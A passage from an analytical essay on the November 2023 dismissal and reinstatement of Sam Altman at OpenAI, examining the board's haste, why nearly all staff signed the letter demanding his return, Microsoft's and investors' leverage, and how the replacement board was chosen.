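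Inexperience accounts for some of this. Directors who had been through a contested dismissal would probably have expected to be asked first why they had done it and who was in charge, and would not have signed until they could answer both questions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, blames the outcome on the board's failure to persuade executives and employees. An experienced board would at least have known that it needed to persuade them.

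This is only part of the explanation, because the directors had shown reasonable judgement on other matters. They had worked out a rule for conflicts of interest before anyone tried to use a conflict against D'Angelo. When Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board, McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner objected, and Altman dropped the idea.

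Fear of discovery probably contributed at least as much to the hurry. Each extra week gave Altman another chance to learn of the plan or replace one of the directors, and losing a single vote would have defeated it. A more experienced board would have faced the same pressure but might have used the time better, by getting a commitment from Murati or finding Shear in October.

Sutskever is also judging a board he sat on. He had been at OpenAI since its founding and was the only one of the four directors who worked there every day. This made him better placed than the other three to know how much the staff liked Altman, yet he was the one who expected them not to mind the dismissal very much.

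## Why most of the staff sided with Altman

Sutskever had expected the staff not to mind the dismissal much, but by the evening of Monday 20 November more than nine in ten had signed a letter threatening to quit. Bret Taylor, chair of the replacement board, cited the letter in 2024 when he answered Toner's criticisms, noting that "over 95%" of employees had asked for Altman's return. That figure is roughly right, but what it shows about Altman depends on why people signed.

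### The letter and its threat

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the demands. The staff wanted every current director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former OpenAI director. The board would have had to appoint the new directors before resigning, because only directors could choose directors under the bylaws.

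The staff's threat to quit was less firm than the headlines suggested. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, in the wording The Guardian quoted, and that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. This wording committed no one to leaving and set no deadline. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. D'Angelo kept his seat, so the staff did not get the resignation of the whole board that they had demanded, but they still stayed.

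The staff wrote little about Altman himself and did not argue that he had been candid with the board. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", objected to Murati being replaced, and repeated Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

The letter's central demand came from the executives. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes a passage showing that the leadership team had already asked the directors to resign, as the "most stabilizing path forward". A group of longtime employees, who had the most influence and the most money at stake, reportedly drafted the letter. Murati signed first and called it "our petition" in a text to Kevin Scott at Microsoft. According to Field, Altman asked Murati during their overnight exchange whether it was time to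 send the letter to the board, so he knew about it too. Hundreds of people may have signed for their own reasons, but the letter was not spontaneous and did not surprise the executives.

The letter began circulating on Monday and gathered signatures quickly. OpenAI had 770 employees, according to an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Tech Monitor reproduced an early count by the journalist Kara Swisher of 505 signatures (66 per cent of 770). The published copy had 599 names (78 per cent), and Silicon Republic reported about 700 by the time it wrote its story. The Decoder then reported 730 (95 per cent), citing an employee, and Field reported more than 750. The last three counts are all above 90 per cent, though the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee.

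### Signing and resigning

Far fewer people quit. The four known by name, Brockman and three senior researchers, all resigned on the Friday. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* named the researchers as Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor. Pachocki was OpenAI's director of research, and his rise had reportedly upset Sutskever. Madry led the company's work on evaluating AI risks.

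More employees may have resigned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* relayed a report by The Information that dozens of employees announced internally on Sunday that they were quitting. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and it is unclear how many of them formally resigned before Altman returned. If "dozens" meant fifty, the total would still be about 7 per cent of the staff.

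Some employees later admitted that they had never wanted to go to Microsoft. Business Insider interviewed several current and former employees, whose accounts Sohail summarised in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. A former employee called the threat to leave a bluff. A current one said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies. These few anonymous employees spoke after the staff had won, and they can't speak for 700 others. But the four known resignations fit their account better than the idea that the staff were ready to leave.

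### Loyalty, anger and the mission

The Friday resignations are the best evidence of personal loyalty. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor took a risk by leaving before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The public messages of support are weaker evidence, because posting them carried little risk. Many employees wrote on X that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that doesn't mention Altman, and the researcher Noam Brown wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united.

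Some of the staff's loyalty was to people other than Altman. A former employee who had left before the dismissal told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI made them think of Brockman and Sutskever, and that it would be "a very different company" without Brockman. The directors had removed Brockman from the board without giving a reason, and the staff demanded his return along with Altman's.

Employees expressed anger at the directors' silence in their letter. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS, the signatories said that senior leaders had tried to accommodate the board's concerns, but that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. An employee could agree with this without having any opinion about Altman's honesty. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said the process had "seriously damaged our trust".

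Others signed because they thought the alternative would be worse for the mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI on preparing the world for superhuman AI, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that she signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety. She believed at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Her testimony helped Musk's side, and by then she was critical of OpenAI's direction, but her reasoning was sensible given what she knew when she signed.

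Some of the employees in Business Insider's report said they had felt pressured to sign. Once 730 of 770 people had signed, Altman could easily identify the forty or so who hadn't if he came back. Toner has said that employees were afraid of him because he had retaliated against critics. But employees who didn't fear Altman could still have felt pressure from colleagues, since someone whose whole team had signed may not have wanted to explain why she hadn't.

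### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees held profit participation units in the capped-profit company rather than ordinary shares. These entitled them to part of any future profits, up to a limit. The units vested over several years, so an employee who left early lost those that had not yet vested.

Sohail gives a typical base salary of $300,000 or more and an equity package worth $2 million over four years. An employee on these terms received $500,000 of equity a year, which was more than the salary, at least on paper.

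Employees' wealth in OpenAI was on paper because the company had no profits to share out in 2023 and they could not sell their interests on a stock exchange. To get cash, they needed to find a buyer another way. Fortune (2023) reported that outside investors had made a tender offer for employees' interests at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the start of December, about two weeks after the dismissal, and the investors had not yet sent the money. Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

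The tender offer's price valued the whole business at $86 billion. Employees would have sold only a small part of it, so the Christian Science Monitor's description of an "$86 billion share sale" is misleading, but the sale could still have made many of them rich. Suppose a hypothetical employee owned interests worth $1 million at the tender price and planned to sell half. The dismissal would have put $500,000 of expected cash in doubt within days, and perhaps much of the value of the other half as well.

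Moving to Microsoft would not have solved this problem. Microsoft's promise to match pay was only verbal at the time, according to Sohail, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the equity people gave up. To preserve that equity, the staff needed Altman to return and their colleagues to stay. They therefore had a strong financial reason to threaten to leave, but an equally strong one not to carry out the threat.

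One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Others probably shared this financial motive. But people who had joined that autumn had little or nothing to sell in the tender, and most of them must have signed too, since 95 per cent of the staff did. They may have hoped for gains later, or been angry, worried about the mission, or unwilling to stand out. The signatures don't show which of these reasons mattered most, and many employees probably had more than one.

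### The threat as a coordination problem

An employee who signed such a letter alone would probably achieve nothing and might lose her job. If almost everyone signed, the board could hardly punish them all. Each person's decision therefore depended on what she expected the others to do.

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 100 employees, each of whom values her job at 100 points. Each thinks her chance of being dismissed for signing equals the share of staff who have not signed. She signs if she values signing at least as much as the expected loss. Someone who values signing at 80 points will accept an 80 per cent chance of dismissal, so she signs once 20 per cent of the staff have signed.

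Now another company guarantees everyone a job. The new job isn't as good, so dismissal still leaves an employee worse off, but only by 50 points. The table shows how many signatures each group needs to see before signing.

| Employees | Value of signing | Signatures needed, no job guaranteed | Signatures needed, job guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
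| 40 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 | 2 | 98 | 96 |

Without the guarantee, only the five keenest employees sign, because the next fifteen need to see twenty signatures first. With the guarantee, all twenty sign at once. That is enough for the group of thirty to sign, and the resulting fifty signatures are enough for the group of forty. The letter ends up with ninety signatures, although nobody's opinion of the chief executive or the board has changed.

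Early signatures matter as much as the guarantee. If the first twenty employees hold back, the group of thirty never sees the ten signatures it needs, and nobody signs. Seventy of the ninety signatories would therefore not have signed first, even with a job waiting for them. We can infer from the total that people were willing to join in, but not how strongly most of them felt.

Microsoft's offer assured OpenAI's staff of jobs if they left. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them. The early signatories of the staff letter included some of the most senior people in the company. An ordinary engineer who saw Murati's name at the top could reasonably conclude that signing was safe, and Sutskever's name suggested that the board was breaking up.

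Carrying out the threat was a separate coordination problem. Suppose an employee had $1 million of unvested equity. She would lose it if she left while nearly all her colleagues stayed. But if nearly all of them left, the equity would be worth very little anyway, and she would be better off at Microsoft than at a company with almost no staff. She would much prefer that everyone stayed, but she would leave if she expected the others to leave. The threat was therefore only partly a bluff, because staff who sincerely disliked the idea of working for Microsoft could still have ended up there if enough of them had come to believe that the rest were leaving.

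### Why Sutskever signed

Sutskever signed the letter even though he was one of the directors whose resignation it demanded. On Monday he wrote on X that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He did not say he would leave the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and he was still a director when the board voted the next day to reinstate Altman.

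Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he said at the trial he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which matches his deposition. The Irish Times reported that staff had increasingly pressured him over the weekend to change sides. The two accounts are compatible, because he may have learned from angry colleagues that the company was in danger.

Sutskever supported the dismissal only while he thought the company would survive it. He apparently did not change his mind about Altman, since he later stood by the substance of his memo, so his reversal is poor evidence that the charge against Altman was false.

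### Why Murati changed sides

Murati's change of side seemed less abrupt to her than it does to outsiders. She had criticised Altman to the directors, accepted his job on Friday, and was working for his return by the end of the weekend. During those days she texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement defending the dismissal. She told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

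She testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Channel NewsAsia, 2026). She especially feared that researchers would leave for Google's DeepMind or Musk's xAI, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes. A key part of her plan to keep the company together was to rally them around OpenAI's largest partners, Microsoft and Salesforce. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, so that it would not lose people "to Demis or Elon", meaning DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and Musk.

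Murati gave her fullest public explanation on 4 June 2026, in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, transcribed as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She said the directors had asked her for feedback on Altman, and that she stood by what she told them. She became interim chief executive at their request. Once she realised that their decision might be catastrophic for the company, she said, she felt she had to act quickly to protect the mission and the team. When Chang asked what would have happened if she hadn't, Murati replied, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded."

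The Chinese news site 凤凰网 changed Murati's claim slightly. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reported her as saying that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned. She may believe this, but Chang had asked about her own actions. She might have held the company together without Altman's return, for instance by staying on as chief executive and defending the board's decision.

Toner thinks Murati should have done that. In testimony that Field reported, Toner said Murati had failed to grasp, "willfully or not", how much the legitimacy of the dismissal depended on her. Chang read out Toner's remark that Murati "was the wind". Murati defended the outcome in her answer but did not respond to the accusation of passivity.

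Murati and Toner could both be right. OpenAI may well have been close to collapse by Sunday night, as Murati says, and her opposition to the decision that had made her interim chief executive may have been part of the reason. Both women also have reputations to protect. In Murati's account, she saved the company, while Toner's account shifts some of the blame for the failed dismissal from the directors to Murati.

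Murati conceded that, in hindsight, she would have "paused more on understanding the transition plan", and added that there had turned out not to be one. The directors should have had a plan, but her remark also suggests that she took the job on Friday without asking what they intended to do next.

### Did the staff know enough to judge?

Taylor's use of the letter implies that the staff knew Altman and had confidence in him. There is some truth in this, since many of them had worked under him for years and had seen much more of how he ran the company than the three independent directors had. If most of the staff had despised him, 700 of them would probably not have signed, even with Microsoft's offer to help.

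The directors' charge concerned what Altman told the board, which ordinary employees had almost no way of observing. If the staff letter reflected informed confidence in him, the signatories who knew most about the charge should have been the most confident. Murati and Sutskever, the two best-informed signatories publicly known, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and still believed it when they signed. They wanted him back because they feared the alternative. Antena 3 reported Murati's testimony that after his return Altman continued to put off important decisions and tell people what he thought they wanted to hear.

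Toner gave a different explanation in her 2024 interview. She said employees were told that either Altman would return with a new board and full control, or OpenAI would be destroyed. This fits the testimony of Campbell and Sutskever, the complaint about missing evidence and the worry about the tender. It also explains how so many people could sign a letter that does not defend Altman's candour.

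Toner's version makes the staff a little too passive, though. By Monday, they could also have kept working while Shear looked into what had happened, which PYMNTS reported was one of his main objectives. Waiting was risky, since the tender was due to close in about two weeks and rivals were already recruiting. But OpenAI would have collapsed only if its staff had left. A single engineer could assume the collapse would happen whatever she did, but the executives who organised the letter could not, because they knew more about the board's reasons and had far more influence over whether people stayed.

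A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that the board was prepared to test employees' willingness to quit. The next day, the board agreed to take Altman back, so nobody knows how many of the signatories would have gone to Microsoft.

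## How Microsoft and other investors put pressure on the board

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat or vote on the nonprofit board. It had influence because it supplied most of what OpenAI needed to operate and could hire nearly everyone who worked there. The staff letter relied on a promise of jobs at Microsoft, and the directors gave way a day after the letter appeared.

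### What Microsoft held in November 2023

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI three times. The terms in the table come from *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman* published on FindLaw.

| Year | Commitment | Most that Microsoft could get back | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer, becomes exclusive cloud supplier and gets a one-year exclusive licence to sell one model |
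| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More computing for OpenAI, wider commercial rights for Microsoft |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from 2025 | More computing, and wider rights again |

The three limits add up to $92 billion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the same figure in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, according to GeekWire's coverage of the trial. Microsoft therefore had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

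Microsoft's strongest leverage over OpenAI was computing power. When it announced its third investment, Microsoft (2023) said that Azure, its cloud service, would run all of OpenAI's research and products. OpenAI could not easily have moved to another supplier, because the chips it needed were scarce everywhere. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, pointed out that Satya Nadella could threaten to cut OpenAI off. OpenAI might have had a good case in court, but the damage would have come long before a judgment. Reports of Nadella's texts and testimony don't mention any such threat. He may not have needed to make one, since the directors presumably knew that ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's computers.

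Microsoft also controlled much of OpenAI's future funding. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the investment came in instalments and that much of it was cloud computing rather than cash. OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022. By autumn 2023 it was reportedly earning about $80 million a month, but Kahn could not establish how fast it was spending.

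According to Albergotti's sources, the licence allowed Microsoft to keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if the two companies fell out. If Microsoft had hired OpenAI's researchers, it could therefore have given them the technology they already knew, while a competitor that hired them would have had to build its models from scratch.

Microsoft had one formal power inside the capped-profit company. A June 2019 OpenAI memo, described by GeekWire, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, changes of structure and payments to partners. Approval depended on how much each investor had contributed, and Microsoft's 85 per cent gave it an effective veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's share of the capital had at one point reached 98 per cent, and that it had never refused a request (GeekWire). He also said that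 the approval rights covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. But the decisions listed in the reports don't include dismissing a chief executive.

Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other, which made some of these powers awkward to use. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency" on its partner. Cutting off OpenAI would have hurt the research that Microsoft was paying for and alarmed the people it most wanted to keep. A job offer put pressure on the directors without causing either problem.

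### Microsoft's five days

Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott on Friday 17 November to warn them, and Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he had been "pretty surprised" and that a director should have contacted OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His public statement that day, in Microsoft's *Exec posts*, was calm, saying that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" and remained committed "to Mira and the team".

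Microsoft's stated support for the board's choice of successor lasted about a day. At 7.42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, and Nadella replied, "Good. Call when done. I have one idea."

By 8.25 that evening Nadella had sent Altman a message from Smith explaining the latest version of the idea. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence", and would file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", to which Altman replied "kk".

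Kahn reported that on Saturday Altman was also negotiating his return to OpenAI, largely at Microsoft's urging. Nadella was therefore encouraging one outcome while preparing for another. He also tried to find out from the directors why they had dismissed Altman. He testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond their public statement, and that he suspected jealousy or poor communication. He called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". Scott's email that Sunday about a rivalry inside OpenAI may have encouraged his suspicion of jealousy.

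On Sunday night, after the board had chosen Emmett Shear to replace Murati, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and "colleagues" would be joining Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In the same statement, he said he looked forward to getting to know Shear. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, quoted a description of the offer as "a poker move for the ages" and credited Nadella with a gain in market value nearly five times what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

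On Monday, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would have more of a role in OpenAI's governance, though he left open whether it would seek a board seat (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

By Tuesday, Nadella was helping to choose OpenAI's new directors. Altman asked him, Scott and Smith for their opinions of possible candidates. In an unredacted copy of the texts, which GeekWire reported on in 2026, Scott's response to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no". Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

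The Microsoft executives did not get everything they wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "so mercurial" that appointing him to the board was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked to speak to Summers, who then joined the board.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points are fair, but the directors could not easily ignore Nadella when he had just offered to hire their staff. When Musk's lawyers asked why none of his candidates had a background in AI safety, he said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he thought OpenAI's problem was its board's immaturity rather than safety. That was a reasonable judgement for an investor who wanted a stable partner, but Nadella was judging what a charity's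 board needed while owing his duty to Microsoft's shareholders.

### Was the job offer a plan or a bargaining move?

Microsoft's preparations suggest that its offer to hire OpenAI's staff was serious. It drafted the subsidiary's papers and estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, which Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The money would have matched employees' pay and the equity they had not yet earned. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although senior people's stakes would have raised the average well above what an ordinary engineer could expect. Altman also treated the offer as real. In a statement Microsoft (2023) published after the settlement, he said he had decided on Sunday evening to join the company.

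However, on Sunday night the subsidiary did not yet legally exist, and employees had only a verbal promise that Microsoft would match their pay. Microsoft's offer could have been either a serious plan after two days of work or a bargaining move.

Nadella said at trial that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band". In his deposition, he said that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing" in "a world of bad choices", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors.

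So Nadella seems to have preferred a working OpenAI to hiring its staff, and hiring its staff to losing them. That made his offer to hire everyone who left a credible threat to the directors, because Microsoft would be worse off if it did nothing. But Microsoft also had good reason to hope that nobody would accept the offer, since it would then save $25 billion and a great deal of trouble. Altman's text to Murati about preparing a "plan b" fits this reading, with his return to OpenAI as the first choice.

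*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes Nadella as saying that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". This explanation is harder to accept because he had offered all those employees jobs elsewhere. He could have helped the board more by repeating Friday's promise to support OpenAI under whoever ran it. His explanation makes sense only if he thought the board could regain control by taking Altman back.

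### Thrive Capital and the tender offer

OpenAI's other investors had much less power than Microsoft. Kahn lists Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia, Tiger Global and several others, none of which supplied computing power or had invested anything close to Microsoft's billions. They mattered mainly because of the pending tender offer, which Thrive was reportedly leading.

Suspending the tender offer would not have reduced OpenAI's operating funds, because the buyers were going to pay employees rather than the company. Kahn reported that the buyers were threatening to pull out, and he saw that the threat gave them influence through the staff.

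The buyers may have been acting out of caution, not to punish the directors. They had agreed to a price for a share of a fast-growing company with its leaders in place, and by Friday night two of those leaders were gone. Any sensible buyer would have reconsidered. But if they were willing to go ahead once Altman returned, the employees waiting for their money couldn't tell whether the buyers were being cautious or putting pressure on the board.

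### Why a lawsuit would have been difficult

Some venture investors also reportedly considered suing. They would have had a weak case under the terms they had accepted.

Those terms put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns. According to the January 2026 ruling, Altman told Musk in March 2019 that he had raised the first round so that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". This was Altman's description, not contract wording, but it is consistent with the investment documents, in which OpenAI had warned investors that the directors might disregard the value of their stakes.

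She would also have had trouble finding a promise that the directors had broken. They owed their fiduciary duty to the charity, and Delaware law lets a partnership agreement restrict or remove duties that a general partner would otherwise owe to investors. No investor is reported to have had a contractual right to keep Altman as chief executive. Microsoft probably had the best chance of finding such a clause, but Albergotti wrote that it was unclear whether the sudden dismissal had breached its contract with OpenAI.

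The investors' most promising argument would have been that the directors acted in bad faith. Delaware law does not let a contract remove the implied duty to deal in good faith, and the investors could have quoted Toner's remark that destroying the company might be consistent with the mission. But the directors could also have used the remark in their defense, by answering that the mission came first under the investors' own agreements and that Toner was applying them.

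Investors would also have struggled to prove a loss. The tender's buyers had not yet paid, so they could keep their money. Existing investors might have pointed to the tender's $86 billion valuation, but the warnings about profit would have counted against them, and the company was still operating. A court would also have been reluctant to order a company to take back a chief executive, and a claim for damages would have taken far longer than the two weeks left before the tender was due to close.

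Musk's later lawsuit shows how unusual the investors' position was. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let him pursue his claim about OpenAI's charitable purpose because he had given money to the charity. Investing in the business did not make anyone a donor, and investors would have been asking a court to protect their returns rather than the charity's purpose.

Even a weak lawsuit could have frightened the directors, who had jobs elsewhere and would have faced months of depositions and legal fees, or at least the worry of getting OpenAI to pay those fees. Investors might have hoped for that effect even if their lawyers expected to lose. But there is no good evidence that the threat changed any director's vote.

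### Did Microsoft decide the outcome?

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff made the strongest claim that Microsoft pressured the board, saying that it had been "instrumental" in Altman's reinstatement and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return and said that he was trying to stabilise OpenAI (Wang). By his account, Microsoft was protecting itself from a staff revolt that had already begun.

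The order of events supports only part of this defence. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on Friday, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. So Nadella was responding to a real danger on Saturday. But most employees had not committed to anything. They signed the staff letter on Monday, after Nadella had announced his plans, and they cited Microsoft's assurance of jobs for everyone. His offer therefore helped cause the threat he says he was responding to.

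Toner's testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft's offer affected the directors. Luciano-Adams quotes her as saying that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She has an interest in blaming a powerful company for the board's defeat, but the letter supports her claim about the threat's credibility.

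If OpenAI's staff had scattered among several companies, a director who worried about reckless AI development might have thought that the field had at least slowed down. A move to Microsoft would have kept them together and outside the charity's control. So by refusing to take Altman back, the board would have given up the charity's influence without taking any power away from him.

Still, the directors were in trouble before Nadella announced anything. By Sunday they had been talking with Altman about his return, their executives were threatening to resign, and they had asked a competitor about a merger. Microsoft did not cause these problems, although it may have encouraged the talks with Altman.

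Microsoft did not gain formal control either. Bret Taylor testified that the outgoing directors appointed the new ones. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports a week later that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would have a seat on the enlarged board. Microsoft got an observer's seat, which it later gave up. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) described the company's part in Altman's return as "key" but "behind-the-scenes". That seems about right, since Microsoft greatly reduced the directors' chances of holding out but could not make them vote for Altman.

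Microsoft's later conduct suggests that it was worried about its dependence on OpenAI. The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that Altman had asked Nadella for billions more in autumn 2023. Nadella was open to the idea at first but changed his mind after the dismissal, even though Altman had come back.

Competition authorities later examined whether Microsoft had too much influence over OpenAI. Zhang reported in BTW Media in 2024 that EU regulators had not applied their merger rules to the partnership, but that British and American authorities were still concerned about it.

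### If Microsoft had offered no jobs

If Nadella had stuck to Friday's statement and offered nobody a job, Altman and Brockman could still have started the company they were already considering, and investors would probably have funded it. But a start-up could not have promised several hundred jobs by Monday morning. It would have needed scarce chips and new models, since it would have had no licence to OpenAI's. Salesforce, Google and others would have hired many of the researchers, but that would have split up the team.

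In the invented company of 100 employees from the discussion of the staff letter, a job guarantee raised the number of signers from five to ninety by reducing the loss from dismissal from 100 points to 50.

Without the guarantee, offers from several rivals might have put the loss somewhere in between. At a loss of 55 points, twenty people would sign at once. The next thirty, who value signing at 45 points, would then face an expected loss of 44 points and sign too, and the letter would still reach ninety signatures. At 70 points, the same thirty would face an expected loss of 56 points and hold back, so the letter would stop at twenty signatures.

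Nobody can say which of these figures better fits OpenAI in November 2023. Good AI researchers had no trouble finding work, which favours the lower figure. Lawyers, office staff and engineers on work visas had more to fear from losing their jobs, and many of them must have signed the letter for it to reach 95 per cent of employees.

Without Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, Murati would still have wanted Altman back, the tender offer would still have been in doubt, and the executives would still have refused to work for the board. Altman might well have returned anyway. But employees would have been threatening to leave separately rather than together, which takes longer to carry out. The directors might have had time for Shear to look into the dismissal before they decided whether to reverse it. If he had found the charge against Altman sound, some employees might have accepted it.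 If not, the directors could have taken Altman back because they had been wrong about him, rather than because Microsoft was ready to hire their staff.

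## The replacement board and the WilmerHale review

Altman needed the directors' votes to return, so they could ask for something in exchange. Their agreement on 21 November 2023 gave him back his job and replaced most of the board.

Altman made some concessions. He and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, so Altman answered to a board on which he had no vote. He also had to accept an independent investigation into his dismissal, which the board promised to commission (9to5Mac, 2024).

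McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. On 22 November, Fortune (2023) reported that their places were still under negotiation and that D'Angelo was the only existing director certain to stay. Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board, became chair, and Larry Summers took the third seat. Fortune wrote that Altman had won "a more favorable board".

In return for leaving, the directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board, kept one of their own on it, and got a promise of an investigation into what had happened. There is no public evidence that they also got a promise of a published report or any say in how the investigation would work.

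D'Angelo kept his seat, although Altman and Brockman had complained in April about his ties to Quora. After the agreement, OpenAI's side cited those same ties to defend his place on the board. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, it described Quora as a large customer and said "we found it helpful to have customer representation on our Board". Either Altman had overstated the conflict in April, or the settlement gave everyone a reason to stop mentioning it.

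| Period | Directors | Votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| During the five days | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 4 |
| After the agreement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 2 of 3 |
| From 8 March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | 4 of 7 |

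### Who chose Taylor and Summers

Taylor testified that the outgoing directors appointed the new ones, and under the bylaws only they could. eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026), a summary of the New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman worked with Nadella to select them. Altman's texts to Microsoft's executives suggest that he had some influence over the choice, but less than that summary describes.

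Taylor's name came from Altman's side. The staff letter, which OpenAI's executives helped to organise, had already suggested him and Will Hurd as directors. Summers looks more like a compromise. Altman wrote to Microsoft's executives that he would accept Summers and asked whether they could live with him, which suggests that Summers was not his own candidate. Hurd did not get a seat, so Altman seems to have had something close to a veto over the new directors, but not a free choice.

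Altman and the departing directors could each reject candidates for the new board, which is how companies in a commercial dispute often pick arbitrators. Altman's veto looks bad because the new board would investigate him, but the selection may have been reasonably fair, since either side could block a biased candidate.

The bigger problem was that Taylor and Summers, unlike arbitrators, had to keep overseeing OpenAI after the review, with Altman as its chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted against him were gone, and the new pair could outvote D'Angelo. They also knew that a second dismissal might bring back the staff revolt. This doesn't prove that they were biased, but they had good reasons to hope for a finding that let Altman stay.

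### Three directors and an observer

OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the three-person board, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* reported. An observer normally attends meetings and reads the board's papers. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal minutes before Altman did, and Nadella had complained about surprises.

Microsoft's observer seat made another such surprise less likely, though not impossible. Boards usually keep the right to meet without observers, especially when taking legal advice, and directors planning to dismiss a chief executive would want to do so. The seat gave Microsoft better information but no additional formal power. Microsoft gave it up later in 2024.

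Taylor said at the start that he meant to step away once the transition was over. The transition took longer than many people expected. The board stayed at three members for 108 days, and The Information ran a column by Lessin titled *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?*

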